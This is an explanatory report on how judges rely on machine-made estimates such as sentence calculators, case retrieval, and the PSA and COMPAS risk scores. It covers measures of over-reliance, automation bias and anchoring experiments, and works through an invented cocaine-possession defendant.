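# Over-reliance on AI-generated estimates in judicial and legal decision-making

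## The estimates judges see and how they are made

Judges in several countries now see a machine-made estimate before they decide a case. It may be the average sentence in similar cases, a suggested range, a list of past judgments, a score for the chance of reoffending, or a chatbot's answer to a typed question. Prosecutors and arbitrators (private judges appointed by the parties to a dispute) can use some of the same tools. In this report, "estimate" means any such output, whether a number, a range or a set of comparable cases, given to someone who must make a legal decision.

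Supporters usually argue that these tools make judges more consistent, since two judges can punish the same conduct very differently. A common concern is over-reliance, which means giving an estimate more weight than its accuracy and relevance to the case justify. Both points come up most often in sentencing, where the law tends to give judges considerable discretion.

### How a sentence is set

A statute sets the maximum penalty for an offence and, for some offences, a minimum. The judge chooses a sentence within that range, which can be very wide. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) gives the example of a fictional bank robber in the US federal courts. The statute allows up to 20 years in prison and sets no minimum, so under the statute alone the judge could impose anything from 0 to 240 months.

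Guidelines narrow the gap. The federal guidelines use a point system in which robbery starts at level 20. The robber in the example stole from a bank (2 levels), brandished a toy gun that counts as a dangerous weapon (3), took more than $20,000 (1) and directed an accomplice (2) who was a minor (2). Pleading guilty in good time and admitting what he did takes off 3 levels, which leaves him at 27. His record puts him in the second of six criminal history categories, and for that level and category the sentencing table gives a range of 78–97 months. Lawyers call facts that raise a sentence aggravating and facts that lower it mitigating.

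The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), so the range does not bind the judge. Since November 2025, federal judges have first calculated the range, then weighed the factors listed in the statute and imposed a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. In 2024, judges used these factors to move away from the guideline result in about 33 percent of sentences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

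Guidelines bind courts in England and Wales more firmly, since judges there must follow the relevant guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. But a guideline can still leave a wide range. For possession of a class A drug such as cocaine, the statutory maximum is seven years in prison. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines, sets the starting point at a fine of 150 percent of the offender's weekly income, with a range from a smaller fine to 51 weeks in custody. Earlier convictions increase the sentence, as does possessing the drug in prison or in front of children. The judge decides by how much, and must consider how old an earlier conviction is and whether it is relevant to the present offence.

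Judges worked with other people's numbers long before they had software. In the federal courts, a probation officer writes a report that proposes a guideline range. The defence receives the report at least 35 days before sentencing and can object to its facts and its law, and the judge must rule on any dispute that affects the sentence. A guideline range has legal authority and a procedure for challenging how it was calculated, and a machine-made estimate may have neither.

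### Five answers about one defendant

Harris, another invented defendant, is 22, and police have found two grams of cocaine on him. He has one earlier conviction, for a minor theft, and he missed a court date last year. He has never served time, faces no other charge and has no history of violence. If he earns £400 a week, the judge's starting point under the English guideline would be a fine of £600. The tools below come from different legal systems, so a single court would be unlikely to use them all, but applying each to Harris shows how little their answers have in common.

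**Statistics on past sentences** come from a database query. The user enters the offence and some facts about the offender, and the software selects matching past cases and displays counts, averages or medians. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information*, for example, needs little more than the guideline, the offence level and the criminal history category, and judges are supposed to consult it only after they have calculated the guideline range. Other databases record more. Preston (2009) described one in New South Wales that records, for each past sentence, whether the offender showed remorse, when he pleaded guilty and what fine he could afford. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Judicial Information Research System (JIRS)* serves lawyers and government agencies as well as judges.

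Suppose a query finds 100 people with Harris's offence and record, of whom courts fined 70 and jailed 30. The average prison term is three months among the 30 who were jailed, or 0.9 months across all 100 if the fines count as zero. Both figures correctly describe what other judges did in other people's cases, and the designer decides which one a judge sees first.

**A recommended sentence** goes further by proposing a punishment for the defendant. The inputs look much the same. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026) describes a Malaysian system that takes facts such as age, occupation, criminal record and the quantity of drugs and returns a sentencing range derived from past cases. The judge sees the recommendation at sentencing, and others may see it too. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reported that it appeared on a huge screen in the courtroom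 at the first Malaysian hearings.

The computation can be an equation fitted to old sentences. One might start at one month, then add half a month for each gram and one month for each earlier conviction. Harris, with two grams and one earlier conviction, would get 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 months. If the designers fitted the equation only to cases that ended in prison, it will propose three months for a man whose counterparts mostly paid a fine. The data show only what courts did, and the designers add the claim that this court should do the same. That claim is easy to miss because people use the name "sentencing calculator" both for tools that return statistics and for tools that suggest a sentence.

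**Retrieved comparable cases** come from software that finds past judgments similar to the current case and ranks them. China's courts have built such systems on a large scale. The user enters keywords, a description of the facts or a draft judgment. In a common design, the software turns each document into a long list of numbers that reflects its wording, then ranks the old judgments by how close their numbers are to the new case's. The output is a reading list for a judge, clerk or lawyer, usually while someone is still preparing the decision. For Harris, the top result might be a man of 23 with two grams of cocaine and a theft on his record who got four months. The two cases look very similar, but if that man had the cocaine on him in a prison, the English guideline treats his case as more serious, and a ranking by overall wording may give that detail very little weight. The judge can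 find this out by opening the listed case, which isn't possible with an average.

**A risk score** is a predicted chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a prominent American example. Judges see it soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release someone before trial and on what conditions. In Harris's case, that would be months before any sentence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from the records of 1.5 million cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which now helps courts use it. The whole method fits on a few pages, and APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists every point value. Harris's result is below, with a dash where a factor plays no part in that score.

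| Factor | Harris | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent (extra point if aged 20 or under) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Other charge pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either sort | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
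| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court date, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **3** | **4** | **1** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **3 out of 6** | **No flag** |

If Harris were 23, his new-arrest score would drop from 3 to 2. If the police had found two kilograms of cocaine instead of two grams, any sentence would be much longer, but all three results would stay the same because the amount of the drug is not among the factors.

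The scores become advice about release only through a local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* requires each locality to draw up this policy, a "Release Conditions Matrix" that matches scores to conditions. Two counties with different matrices could give Harris different conditions on the same forecast.

**A language model's answer** has the least fixed form of these estimates, because the judge can type anything and the model replies in prose. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, a word or part of a word at a time. Further training shapes those continuations into helpful replies. A judge can consult one at any stage of a case, and others in the courtroom may not know unless the judge mentions it.

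Some courts have taken a more formal approach. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, had a model under development to draft rulings in drink-driving cases. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that its training material came from rulings issued from 1996 to 2021. A month later the Taipei Times (2023) quoted critics who objected that the machine-written reasons might contain errors the model's users could not detect. Models have become far more capable since then, and many can now search case law or run a calculation before they reply. That helps, but it also means that an answer to "What sentence should Harris get?" may mix a real statistic, a real judgment and a plausible guess in the same tone, leaving the reader to work out which is which.

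Harris now has five answers, but only the calculator's and perhaps the chatbot's address what his sentence should be. The database shows what sentences others received, the calculator gives three months, the search engine finds a man similar to him, the checklist rates his risk of missing court at 4 out of 6, and the chatbot produces a paragraph that reads like a lawyer's.

### Weighted checklists

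The tools described as artificial intelligence in court are mostly no more elaborate than the table above. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that most tools in use rest on classical statistics. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The review found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Its explanation is that machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a risk tool typically uses a handful of facts about age, record and employment.

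COMPAS, the best-known risk tool, looks more imposing. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells it to courts and correctional agencies, and a defendant named Loomis took its use at his sentencing to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It draws on 137 questionnaire items, by the count of Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Yet the final step is a sum. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the one for violent reoffending, which in tidier notation is:

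violence score = (w₁ × history of violence) + (w₂ × problems with work and education) + (w₃ × history of non-compliance) − (w₄ × age) − (w₅ × age at first arrest)

Each w is a weight, larger for factors more strongly associated with new violent offences in the company's data. The software then compares the total with the totals of a reference group of offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means that about 30 percent of the group looks less risky than this person and 60 percent looks riskier. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. These scores and labels are relative to the reference group. According to the guide, a low decile within a very violent group would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

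Age strongly affects the score. The guide gives the example of a man of 51 with five arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, the first at 33. His score is in decile 3, which is low. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, the same history would put him in decile 8. The violence score leaves out the current offence because, according to the guide, the company's research found that a violent current offence did little to predict general violent reoffending. The omission may be sound for forecasting, but it means the score doesn't reflect the seriousness of the current offence, which a sentencing judge must consider first.

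Outsiders cannot check how a COMPAS score is calculated, as they can with the PSA, because Northpointe does not publish its weights. Rudin and her colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that scores did not seem to fall with age in the straight line that the documentation implies. They could not confirm this because only the company has the formula. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) describes an eight-item version for pretrial release, which its developers fitted to data on 2,831 felony defendants from one Michigan county. When asked in the factsheet's questionnaire how the scale accounts for missing information, Equivant answered, "It doesn't." The company was then testing an unweighted seven-item replacement for California.

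Rudin and her colleagues point to research in which models simple enough for a judge to memorise predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones. But few judges will calculate a score themselves. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids even assessors to calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error, though it also requires the report to list the person's result on every factor. The judge therefore receives a score already calculated by a computer, which may carry more authority than a checklist of nine factors filled in by hand.

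### Predicting conduct and predicting sentences

Unlike the other estimates, risk scores can be proved wrong by events. The court will learn whether Harris comes back, and over many defendants one can count how often the forecasts succeed. A review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure, the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If one picks at random a defendant who failed on release and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score about two times in three.

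The test is imperfect because a "new arrest" records what the police did, which is not quite the same as what the person did, and because developers can learn only from people whom courts released. About half of the 1.5 million cases collected to develop the PSA could not be used because the person had stayed in detention or the record was incomplete. COMPAS's pretrial scale has the same gap in its data.

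A predicted sentence has no comparable test, because no later event shows whether three months was the correct sentence for Harris. One can check whether a calculator reproduces what judges did, but if judges were too hard on cocaine users for twenty years, a calculator that matches them perfectly is too hard on them as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk scores partly because a missed court date gives a clear benchmark, which is lacking for the rightness of a legal outcome.

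Even a perfect forecast of a defendant's conduct would not determine the sentence, because judges can disagree about what punishment is for. If Harris has a 40 percent chance of another arrest, one judge may see grounds for prison, another for drug treatment, and a third may think that people should be punished only for what they have already done.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as f(X), a function of recorded facts X, and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant things that the judge notices and the data lack, such as remorse, and ε stands for noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's irritating manner. They wrote this notation for forecasts of reoffending, but it also works well enough for criminal sentences. An estimate based on X alone leaves out both the judge's ε and the judge's U.

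Suppose two judges each see "three months" on the screen in Harris's case. One is erratic and, at the end of a bad day, was about to impose nine months. The other had noticed that Harris entered treatment the week after his arrest, and was inclined towards a fine. Both impose three months. The first judge used the estimate to correct a mistake and the second used it instead of thinking the case through, but their judgments may read exactly alike. The central question about these tools is how often each of these happens, and how anyone could tell which had occurred.

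## What counts as over-reliance

A judge relies on an estimate to the extent that it changes the decision the judge would otherwise have made. Both of Harris's judges relied on the calculator, since neither would have imposed three months without it. A judge who distrusts a calculator but follows it anyway is still relying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on machines to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk.

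Reliance is justified when the weight a judge gives an estimate matches its accuracy and its relevance to the case. Over-reliance means giving the estimate more weight than that, and under-reliance means giving it less. Under-reliance can also hurt defendants. For example, a judge might ignore a reliable forecast that a defendant will almost certainly return to court, and jail him before trial on a hunch.

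### Why agreement rates mislead

The rate at which judges follow a tool's recommendations can overstate or understate their reliance on it, though it is the easiest measure. A judge who reads a file, settles on 10 months and then finds that the tool also suggests 10 has agreed with it without relying on it. Another judge is inclined towards 12 months, sees a suggestion of 20 and imposes 16. The court's statistics would record this as an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, although the tool added four months to the sentence.

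Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the problem of coincidental agreement by counting only the cases in which the person and the machine start out with different answers:

reliance level = P(final decision = tool's recommendation, given that the tool's recommendation ≠ the person's own)

In a hypothetical example, two courts each decide 100 bail cases with the same tool. Judges in the first court would have reached the tool's answer in 70 cases without seeing it, and they follow it in 15 of the other 30. Judges in the second court would have reached it in only 40 cases, and they follow it in 45 of the other 60. Both courts report 85 percent agreement, but the reliance level is 50 percent in the first and 75 percent in the second. Override rates, a common statistic for risk scores in US courts, don't show this difference either,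 because judges in both courts override the tool in 15 percent of cases.

Measuring reliance requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise. A judge who finds the estimate at the top of the file never gives that first answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a conversation with a chatbot can shape how a user frames the problem long before any decision, so there may be no separate first answer to record. Researchers can address this by showing the estimate in a random half of cases, which measures the tool's average effect but does not identify which judges it influenced.

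### The weight of advice

For decisions that are numbers, such as months in prison, psychologists use a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

For the judge who went from 12 months to 16 after seeing 20, this is (16 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. The weight can also fall outside that range. It would be −0.25 if the judge who started at 12 months had reacted against the suggestion and imposed 10. When the first judgment equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, which is the right result for the judge who had already settled on 10.

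*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average. It also cites a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54 percent of the way towards an AI's advice on average.

Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how good the advice is. If the judge's errors and the tool's errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the tool this weight:

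best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + tool's error variance)

If a judge and a tool are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their estimates should get equal weight. If the tool's typical error is half the size of the judge's, the judge's error variance is four times the tool's, and the best weight on the tool's estimate is 0.8. Independence is a strong assumption in court, though, because the judge and the tool often work from the same record. Harris's missed court date raises his risk score and has probably already worried the judge, so a judge who treats the score as new evidence counts the missed date twice.

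The weight of advice also does not measure how a judge reached the final number. Suppose two judges each start at 12 months and then see an estimate of 20. One splits the difference. The other wonders why the estimate is so high, rereads the file and finds an aggravating fact she had overlooked, which she thinks is worth four more months. Both have a weight of 0.5, although only the second reconsidered the case.

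### Right answers and good bets

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check reliance against it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which person and machine disagree into four kinds:

| First judgment | Machine's advice | Final decision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine |
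| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Other researchers count any wrong decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used this broader definition and ten that accounted for the person's first judgment, as the table does. Rates of over-reliance from the two groups are therefore hard to compare. The broader definition has the same flaw as an agreement rate, because it treats a shared mistake as the machine's influence.

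A deeper problem with grading reliance by results is that identical decisions can get different grades. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates this with two identical loan applications, and the same can happen with bail. If two defendants have the same record and the tool gives both a good chance of returning to court, a judge might release both, only for one to return and the other to disappear. Graded by results, the judge relied correctly on the tool in the first case and over-relied in the second, though nobody could have told the defendants apart beforehand. The paper instead grades the strategy, so that relying on a machine is appropriate when one should expect it to do better than one's own judgment, even if it turns out to be wrong. Defining over-reliance by the weight an estimate deserves follows the same principle.

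Guo and colleagues found that judging reliance by results can lead to contradictory conclusions. In several experiments, people with a tool did better than people without one but worse than the tool alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more often. Yet when researchers labelled the individual decisions, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too often. Separating how often people follow a tool from how well they choose when to follow it resolves the contradiction.

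Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about 100 defendants, and a careful reader of the files could see that the tool is right about 60 of them and the judge about 40. The judge follows the tool 60 times, which is the right number. But her own view was correct in 20 of those cases, and she overrules the tool in 20 others where she should have followed it. She ends up right 60 times, the same as if she had always followed the tool. Telling her to trust the tool less would not help, because her problem is recognizing which cases it gets right.

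### When deference helps

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a judge's forecast differs from the tool's because it also draws on unrecorded facts (U) and contains noise (ε). In making the decision (D), the judge may also weigh aims such as deterrence and retribution, which neither forecast addresses. The tool's effect is the difference between the decision a judge would make alone and the one the same judge would make after seeing the tool's forecast.

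Deferring to a model improves a forecast when most of what the judge adds to the record is noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an example from a 2018 bail study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions. Simulated decisions based on that model did better at reducing crime than the judges' actual decisions, probably because the model learned the judges' general approach without the errors they made on bad days.

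Deference does harm when a judge sets aside relevant information that is missing from the data, as Harris's second judge did with the treatment, or when the recorded facts are wrong. A judge can also give an accurate forecast too much weight in the decision, for example by treating a high risk score as a sign that the offence was more serious.

In practice, judges can find it hard to tell U from ε. A judge can easily confuse remorse, which may be relevant, with a pleasant manner, which is not. So a judge's sincere belief that a case is special is weak evidence that it is.

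### Sentences have no answer key

No later event shows what the right sentence was, so nobody can calculate the error variance of a judge's sentences or a calculator's, and the formula for the best weight cannot be applied. Ibrahim and colleagues say that over-reliance is harder to detect where there are no clear benchmarks for a correct answer. They propose instead checking whether the user achieved the desired outcome. This has limited use in sentencing, because judges disagree about which outcome a sentence should achieve.

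Researchers can still demonstrate over-reliance on a sentence estimate in some situations. If a number has nothing to do with the case, any shift in the judge's sentence towards it is over-reliance. Experiments on anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later numerical judgment, use this logic. Researchers can also plant an error in the estimate. If a calculator's printout for Harris lists two kilograms of cocaine instead of two grams, a judge who adopts the resulting sentence has over-relied on the calculator, whatever the right sentence may be.

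A third approach is to record whether judges open the cases a search engine lists or check the facts that went into a calculation. Heavy reliance with little checking is a warning sign, but it isn't proof of over-reliance, because a judge may skip the check if she already knows the file well.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and searching for information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of the evidence from healthcare, defines it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". A longer definition from the same review, quoted in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, describes people accepting computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.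 The longer definition is more useful for courts because it identifies the judge's own search for information as what is lost.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. Harris's risk score includes a missed court date, and a judge might detain him because of the score even though a letter in the file shows he was in hospital that day. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Harris's assessment has no flag for violence, so the judge might not read the page of the police report where he threatens a witness. Some courts use deviation alerts, which warn that a draft judgment differs from past ones, and a judge could take the absence of an alert to mean that the draft is sound. Override rates do not measure errors of omission, because the machine gave no advice to override.

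The best measurements of over-reliance come from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after receiving wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

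A radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions were designed to look trustworthy and then fail often, the experiment measured how far experts can be misled, not how often they are misled at work. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that experience alone will protect judges. Most research on reliance cannot test whether experience helps, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

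### Blind trust and careful mistakes

Automation bias and over-reliance usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when a judge adopts every forecast from an accurate risk tool without comparing it with the file. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and a machine that is right 99.999 percent of the time, and concludes that an uncertain person should defer to the machine. Raees and Papangelis, however, argue that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying, and that their reliance is not appropriate even if their results are good.

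The disagreement is partly about whether to assess the weight the judge gives the forecasts or whether she checks them. She may be giving them no more weight than they deserve, in which case she is not over-relying on them. But she has stopped checking, which is automation bias, and she will over-rely as soon as a file contains something important that the tool does not record. That will happen fairly often with real risk tools, which are far less than 99.999 percent accurate.

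A judge can over-rely on a poor sentencing calculator without being careless. Suppose he reads the manual, tries the tool on some old cases, decides that it is sound, and changes Harris's sentence from a fine to three months in prison. The manual did not mention that the designers had fitted the equation only to cases that ended in prison. Most people in comparable cases were fined, so the calculator's estimate deserved little weight. The judge over-relied on it because he gave it more weight than it deserved, regardless of who was to blame. If he had decided on three months himself and then found that the calculator agreed, he would not have relied on it.

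### Three reasons to defer

Suppose three judges each lean towards a 12-month sentence, see a suggestion of 20 months and impose 16. Their weight of advice is the same, but they may have adjusted their sentences for different reasons, so what helps one might not help the others.

One judge thought about the case properly, but the AI's estimate of 20 had become her point of comparison. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier figures did. Telling this judge to be careful may not help much, because she believes she was. It makes more sense to have her write down the sentence she would give before she sees the estimate. Raees and Papangelis list several measures that improved reliance in experiments, including "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept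 its advice.

Another judge had forty cases that day and used the estimate to save effort. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The pathologists also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Wrong advice did not overturn their correct assessments more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

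This judge needs more time, or estimates that are quicker to check. An explanation helps only if it makes the estimate easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* compares a maze with a prediction of reoffending. If a machine draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check the route in seconds. A list of the factors behind Harris's risk score shows how the tool produced the score, but it doesn't let the judge check whether Harris will come back.

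The last judge follows the tool because she fears criticism. If she departs from its recommendation and the offender commits a serious crime, a newspaper can report that she ignored the computer, whereas if she follows it she can share the blame. She may have read the whole file, formed her own view and concluded that the tool is poor, so writing down her own judgment first or having a lighter caseload would not change what she does. She would need to know that appeal courts and court administrators will examine her sentence equally closely whether it follows the tool or departs from it.

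## How a number shifts a sentence

A judge who sees an estimate can think hard about a case and still reach a number closer to that estimate than she would have otherwise. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the estimate the anchor. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. People whose wheel stopped at 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and those whose wheel stopped at 65 guessed 45 percent.

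### Sentences by dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack applied this design to criminal law in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, 52 junior lawyers in Germany read the relevant law and the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. Each lawyer wrote the demand down, judged whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence.

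Lawyers whose dice came to three imposed about five months on average, and those whose dice came to nine imposed about eight. The anchoring index expresses the size of this pull:

anchoring index = (average sentence after the high number − average sentence after the low number) / (high number − low number)

Here the index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5, so each extra month on the dice added about half a month to the sentence. An index of 0 would mean that the number had no effect, and an index of 1 that each extra month on the dice added a full month. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require a first judgment, because it compares two groups. But it would also be 0.5 if half the lawyers copied the dice and half ignored them.

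Afterwards, 79 percent of the lawyers described the demand as irrelevant to their decision, according to Englich's 2006 review of this research, *Blind or Biased?*. Englich suggests that the other 21 percent may have noticed in hindsight that the demand had influenced them, so they did not necessarily believe that a number from a dice roll was legally relevant.

Experience offered little protection against this effect. In a companion experiment, a random demand also shifted the sentences of 39 judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience, even though they were told it was random. In related experiments, specialists in criminal law differed from other lawyers only in being more confident in their sentences, and confidence was unrelated to how much the number had influenced them. A judge's assurance that an estimate did not influence her is therefore weak evidence.

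These experiments were small, and with 52 participants, the dice experiment's margin of error runs from a small effect to a very large one. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that pooled 2,601 results from earlier studies in many fields, found a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the numbers were random. The effect also shrank when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The dice experiment may therefore overstate how much a plainly arbitrary number would change a real sentence.

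### Why people move towards a number

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose a judge would accept anything from one to four months for Harris. If she starts from a suggestion of ten months, she works down to four, the first figure that seems acceptable. If she starts from zero, she stops at one. The effect of a three-month suggestion is harder to explain this way, because she already finds three months acceptable and has no reason to adjust. Englich cites evidence that insufficient adjustment matters only for implausible starting points that people think up themselves, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

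Englich prefers an explanation based on selective recall. To decide whether ten months is right for Harris, the judge looks for facts that would justify it, such as the earlier theft and the missed court date. Those facts then come to mind more easily when she chooses her own figure. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by adding a task to the dice experiment. Between judging the demand and passing sentence, participants sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those given the high demand sorted the incriminating words much faster than those given the low demand. Selective recall may also explain why experience doesn't help, since an experienced judge can think of more reasons for whatever number she is considering.

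A judge may also take a number as a hint about the usual sentence. A judge who sees "ten months" may assume that someone had grounds for it and that similar offenders get about that much. This is a natural way to read a prosecutor's demand, and even more so an average of past sentences, but it does not explain why a roll of the dice also affects sentences.

Some psychologists have proposed instead that an anchor distorts the scale, so that five months feels short to someone who has just thought about ten. This distortion should disappear once the person considers another number on the same scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random numbers before estimating anything, and each estimate still leaned towards the number paired with that object. But the debate was far from settled when Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues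 (2021) reviewed it in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, and they thought selective recall and scale distortion might each explain some cases.

Which explanation is right matters for courts. A judge who took the calculator's three months as a hint can discount that figure once she learns that the designers used only cases that ended in prison. If the number changed which facts she remembers, the same warning may come too late. She will sincerely cite real facts, and her written reasons will show no trace of the calculator.

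Selective recall also implies that evaluating a number strengthens its influence. Most of the German experiments asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before they passed sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that anchoring can vanish without this question, citing a study in which a spectator shouted a suggested sentence across the courtroom. Judges don't ordinarily have to respond to a spectator, but a rule that they must explain why they accept or reject a machine's estimate would make them do this kind of comparison, and might strengthen the influence it was meant to limit.

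### Figures that should not count

American researchers have run a long series of similar experiments with sitting judges, mostly on damages in civil cases. For *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on it. They imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and their sentences also varied with the order in which they saw the cases. The finding about units matters for software because the designer of a sentencing calculator decides whether it displays "36 months" or "3 years".

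The table shows results from this group's experiments, as Bystranowski and colleagues calculated them. Each row compares judges who saw a number with judges who did not. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Number the judges saw | Judges compared | d |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold named in a meritless motion (2000) | 116 | 0.42 |
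| Figure in evidence the law told them to ignore (2005), two comparisons | 100 and 75 | 0.58 and 0.86 |
| Award on a television court show (2009) | 82 | 0.69 |
| Legal cap on damages, Canadian judges (2015) | 112 | 0.46 |
| Legal cap on damages, US judges (2015) | 58 | 0.95 |
| Low award on a television court show (2015) | 150 | 0.33 |
| High award on a television court show (2015) | 149 | 0.14 |

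The motion in the top row argued that the plaintiff's claim was worth less than the $75,000 minimum. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that the motion lowered awards by 29 percent. The effect of the high television award is too small to distinguish from chance. Judges can evidently disregard some numbers better than others, but a legal instruction to disregard a number did not reliably help.

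Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. The average effect was 0.58 when researchers compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and 0.91 when they compared a high number with a low one. With an effect of 0.58, a randomly chosen person who saw a high number gives a higher figure than a randomly chosen person who saw none about two times in three. These averages may be somewhat inflated, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

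### Competing demands

In German trials, the prosecutor demands a sentence first and the defence answers with its own. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that the prosecutor's demand affects the defence's, so the two may not cancel out. They gave defence lawyers a rape case with a prosecution demand of 12 or 34 months. Those who saw 34 months recommended higher sentences for their own client, and none of them said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then passed these recommendations on to judges and prosecutors acting as judges. The prosecutor's demand influenced the final sentence mostly through its effect on the defence lawyer's recommendation.

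In another experiment that Englich reviews, researchers gave the defence either its three strongest or its three weakest arguments and varied the sentence the prosecutor demanded. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but only the prosecutor's demand changed the sentences they gave.

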